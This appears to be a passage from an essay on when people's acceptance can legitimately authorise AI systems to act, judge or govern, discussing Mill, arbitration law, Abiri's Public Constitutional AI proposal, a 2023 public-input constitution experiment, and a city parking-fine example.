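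The other reply comes from John Stuart Mill, who discussed contracts of slavery in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought we should respect a person's choices for the sake of her freedom, and that this reason no longer holds when she sells herself into slavery, because she gives up that freedom. His argument applies to any agreement that gives an AI system power over a person's affairs and denies her the means to take it back. A law based on it would leave most delegation alone, because the person can cancel it later.

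Legislators have also protected a right without removing the choice. A 2022 US law lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they signed an arbitration agreement beforehand, though they can still choose arbitration once the dispute exists. Similarly, under European law, a consumer isn't bound by an agreement made before a dispute if it deprives her of the right to go to court. A rule like this could cover AI rulings.

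### An AI constitution written by the public

None of these remedies solves the problem of the 1,000 people who each gain by accepting a service that leaves them all worse off, because they need to decide together. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) is the most developed proposal for doing so with AI.

It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. The company writes principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments help train the final system.

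Abiri finds two obstacles to the legitimacy of such systems. The opacity deficit is that people can't follow how a system reached its decision or see the general rules behind it. Published principles let people see the general rules, but a rejected applicant may still not learn why the system rejected her. The political community deficit is that the system doesn't belong to any society whose members argue about their common rules. A constitution written by a private company doesn't address this, because the company is asking everyone else to trust its political choices.

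Abiri proposes that the public write the principles through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Companies and governments running frontier models in the country would be required, or given strong incentives, to use the resulting constitution in training. Special AI courts would build up a body of decisions showing developers how to apply its broad principles. Abiri calls this a thought experiment and asks readers to assume that the training method does what its developers claim. That is a large assumption, because a system could be trained on an admirable constitution and still not follow it.

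In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests, and showed less bias across nine social categories.

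The experiment showed that developers can build a working model from public opinions. It didn't give the model any authority, because about 250 million other American adults had no vote, and the company chose the participants, edited their statements and decided what to do with the result.

Ireland has shown how a small group's work can inform a decision that gets its authority from a public vote. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Parliament then held a referendum in May 2018, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

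A majority can vote for something that harms everyone else. The 2023 experiment used a scoring method that gives smaller groups some protection. Its software sorted participants into groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it.

Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and another has 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.49. However, this method tends to drop contested questions, which governments often have to settle. On such questions, inalienable rights protect a minority better because they limit what the majority can decide, whatever the score.

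Abiri's proposal also leaves a gap, because agreeing with an AI system's principles doesn't mean agreeing to give it power. Nearly everyone might agree that a system should be honest and impartial without wanting it to run the courts. A constitution that sets out how a system should behave can't authorise it to govern unless voters also approve the particular powers it will have.

### What each kind of acceptance could support

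The table applies these remedies to five kinds of acceptance. It assumes that no separate law authorises the AI system's role, and that people can cancel a service without losing anything essential.

| Acceptance | Reversible service | Use of data | Delegated action | Binding adjudication | Governing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread click | Yes, on ordinary terms | Expected, low-risk uses | Routine steps in a task the person requested | No | No |
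| Untouched default | Yes, if easy to switch off | Low-risk uses | No | No | No |
| Continued use after notice | Yes, if leaving is easy | No important new uses | No new powers | No | No |
| Informed, specific opt-in | Yes | Yes, for the stated purpose | Yes, within stated limits | Yes, for an existing dispute, with a fair alternative | No |
| Public vote on a stated power | Yes, as a public service | Yes, within legal limits | Public business only | Yes, with an appeal to a person | Yes, if limited and revocable |

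A vote differs from the other four in more than strength. People can vote on how a city spends taxes, but their vote can't authorise an agent to shop with Dana's bank card.

Suppose Dana's city runs its car parks through an app with an AI assistant. When she clicks past the unread terms, she lets the city use her number plate to charge her for parking. The assistant is on by default, so it may remind her that her time is running out, but it shouldn't extend her stay at her expense. If the city then emails users to say that AI will decide all appeals against parking fines, Dana doesn't agree to that by continuing to park there.

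Suppose a woman receives a $60 fine, and the city offers her a final AI ruling within two days or a free hearing with an official in six weeks. She reads the explanation and chooses the AI. Her choice is a good reason to hold her to its ruling on this fine, but it doesn't cover her next fine or anyone else's.

The city would have to hold a vote of its residents before sending every appeal to the AI. The ballot would have to state which fines the system would judge, for how many years, and which officials could overturn its rulings. If the measure passed, residents who had voted against it would have to accept it too, as they accept a speed limit they opposed. They could still appeal to an official and campaign to end the system at the next vote.
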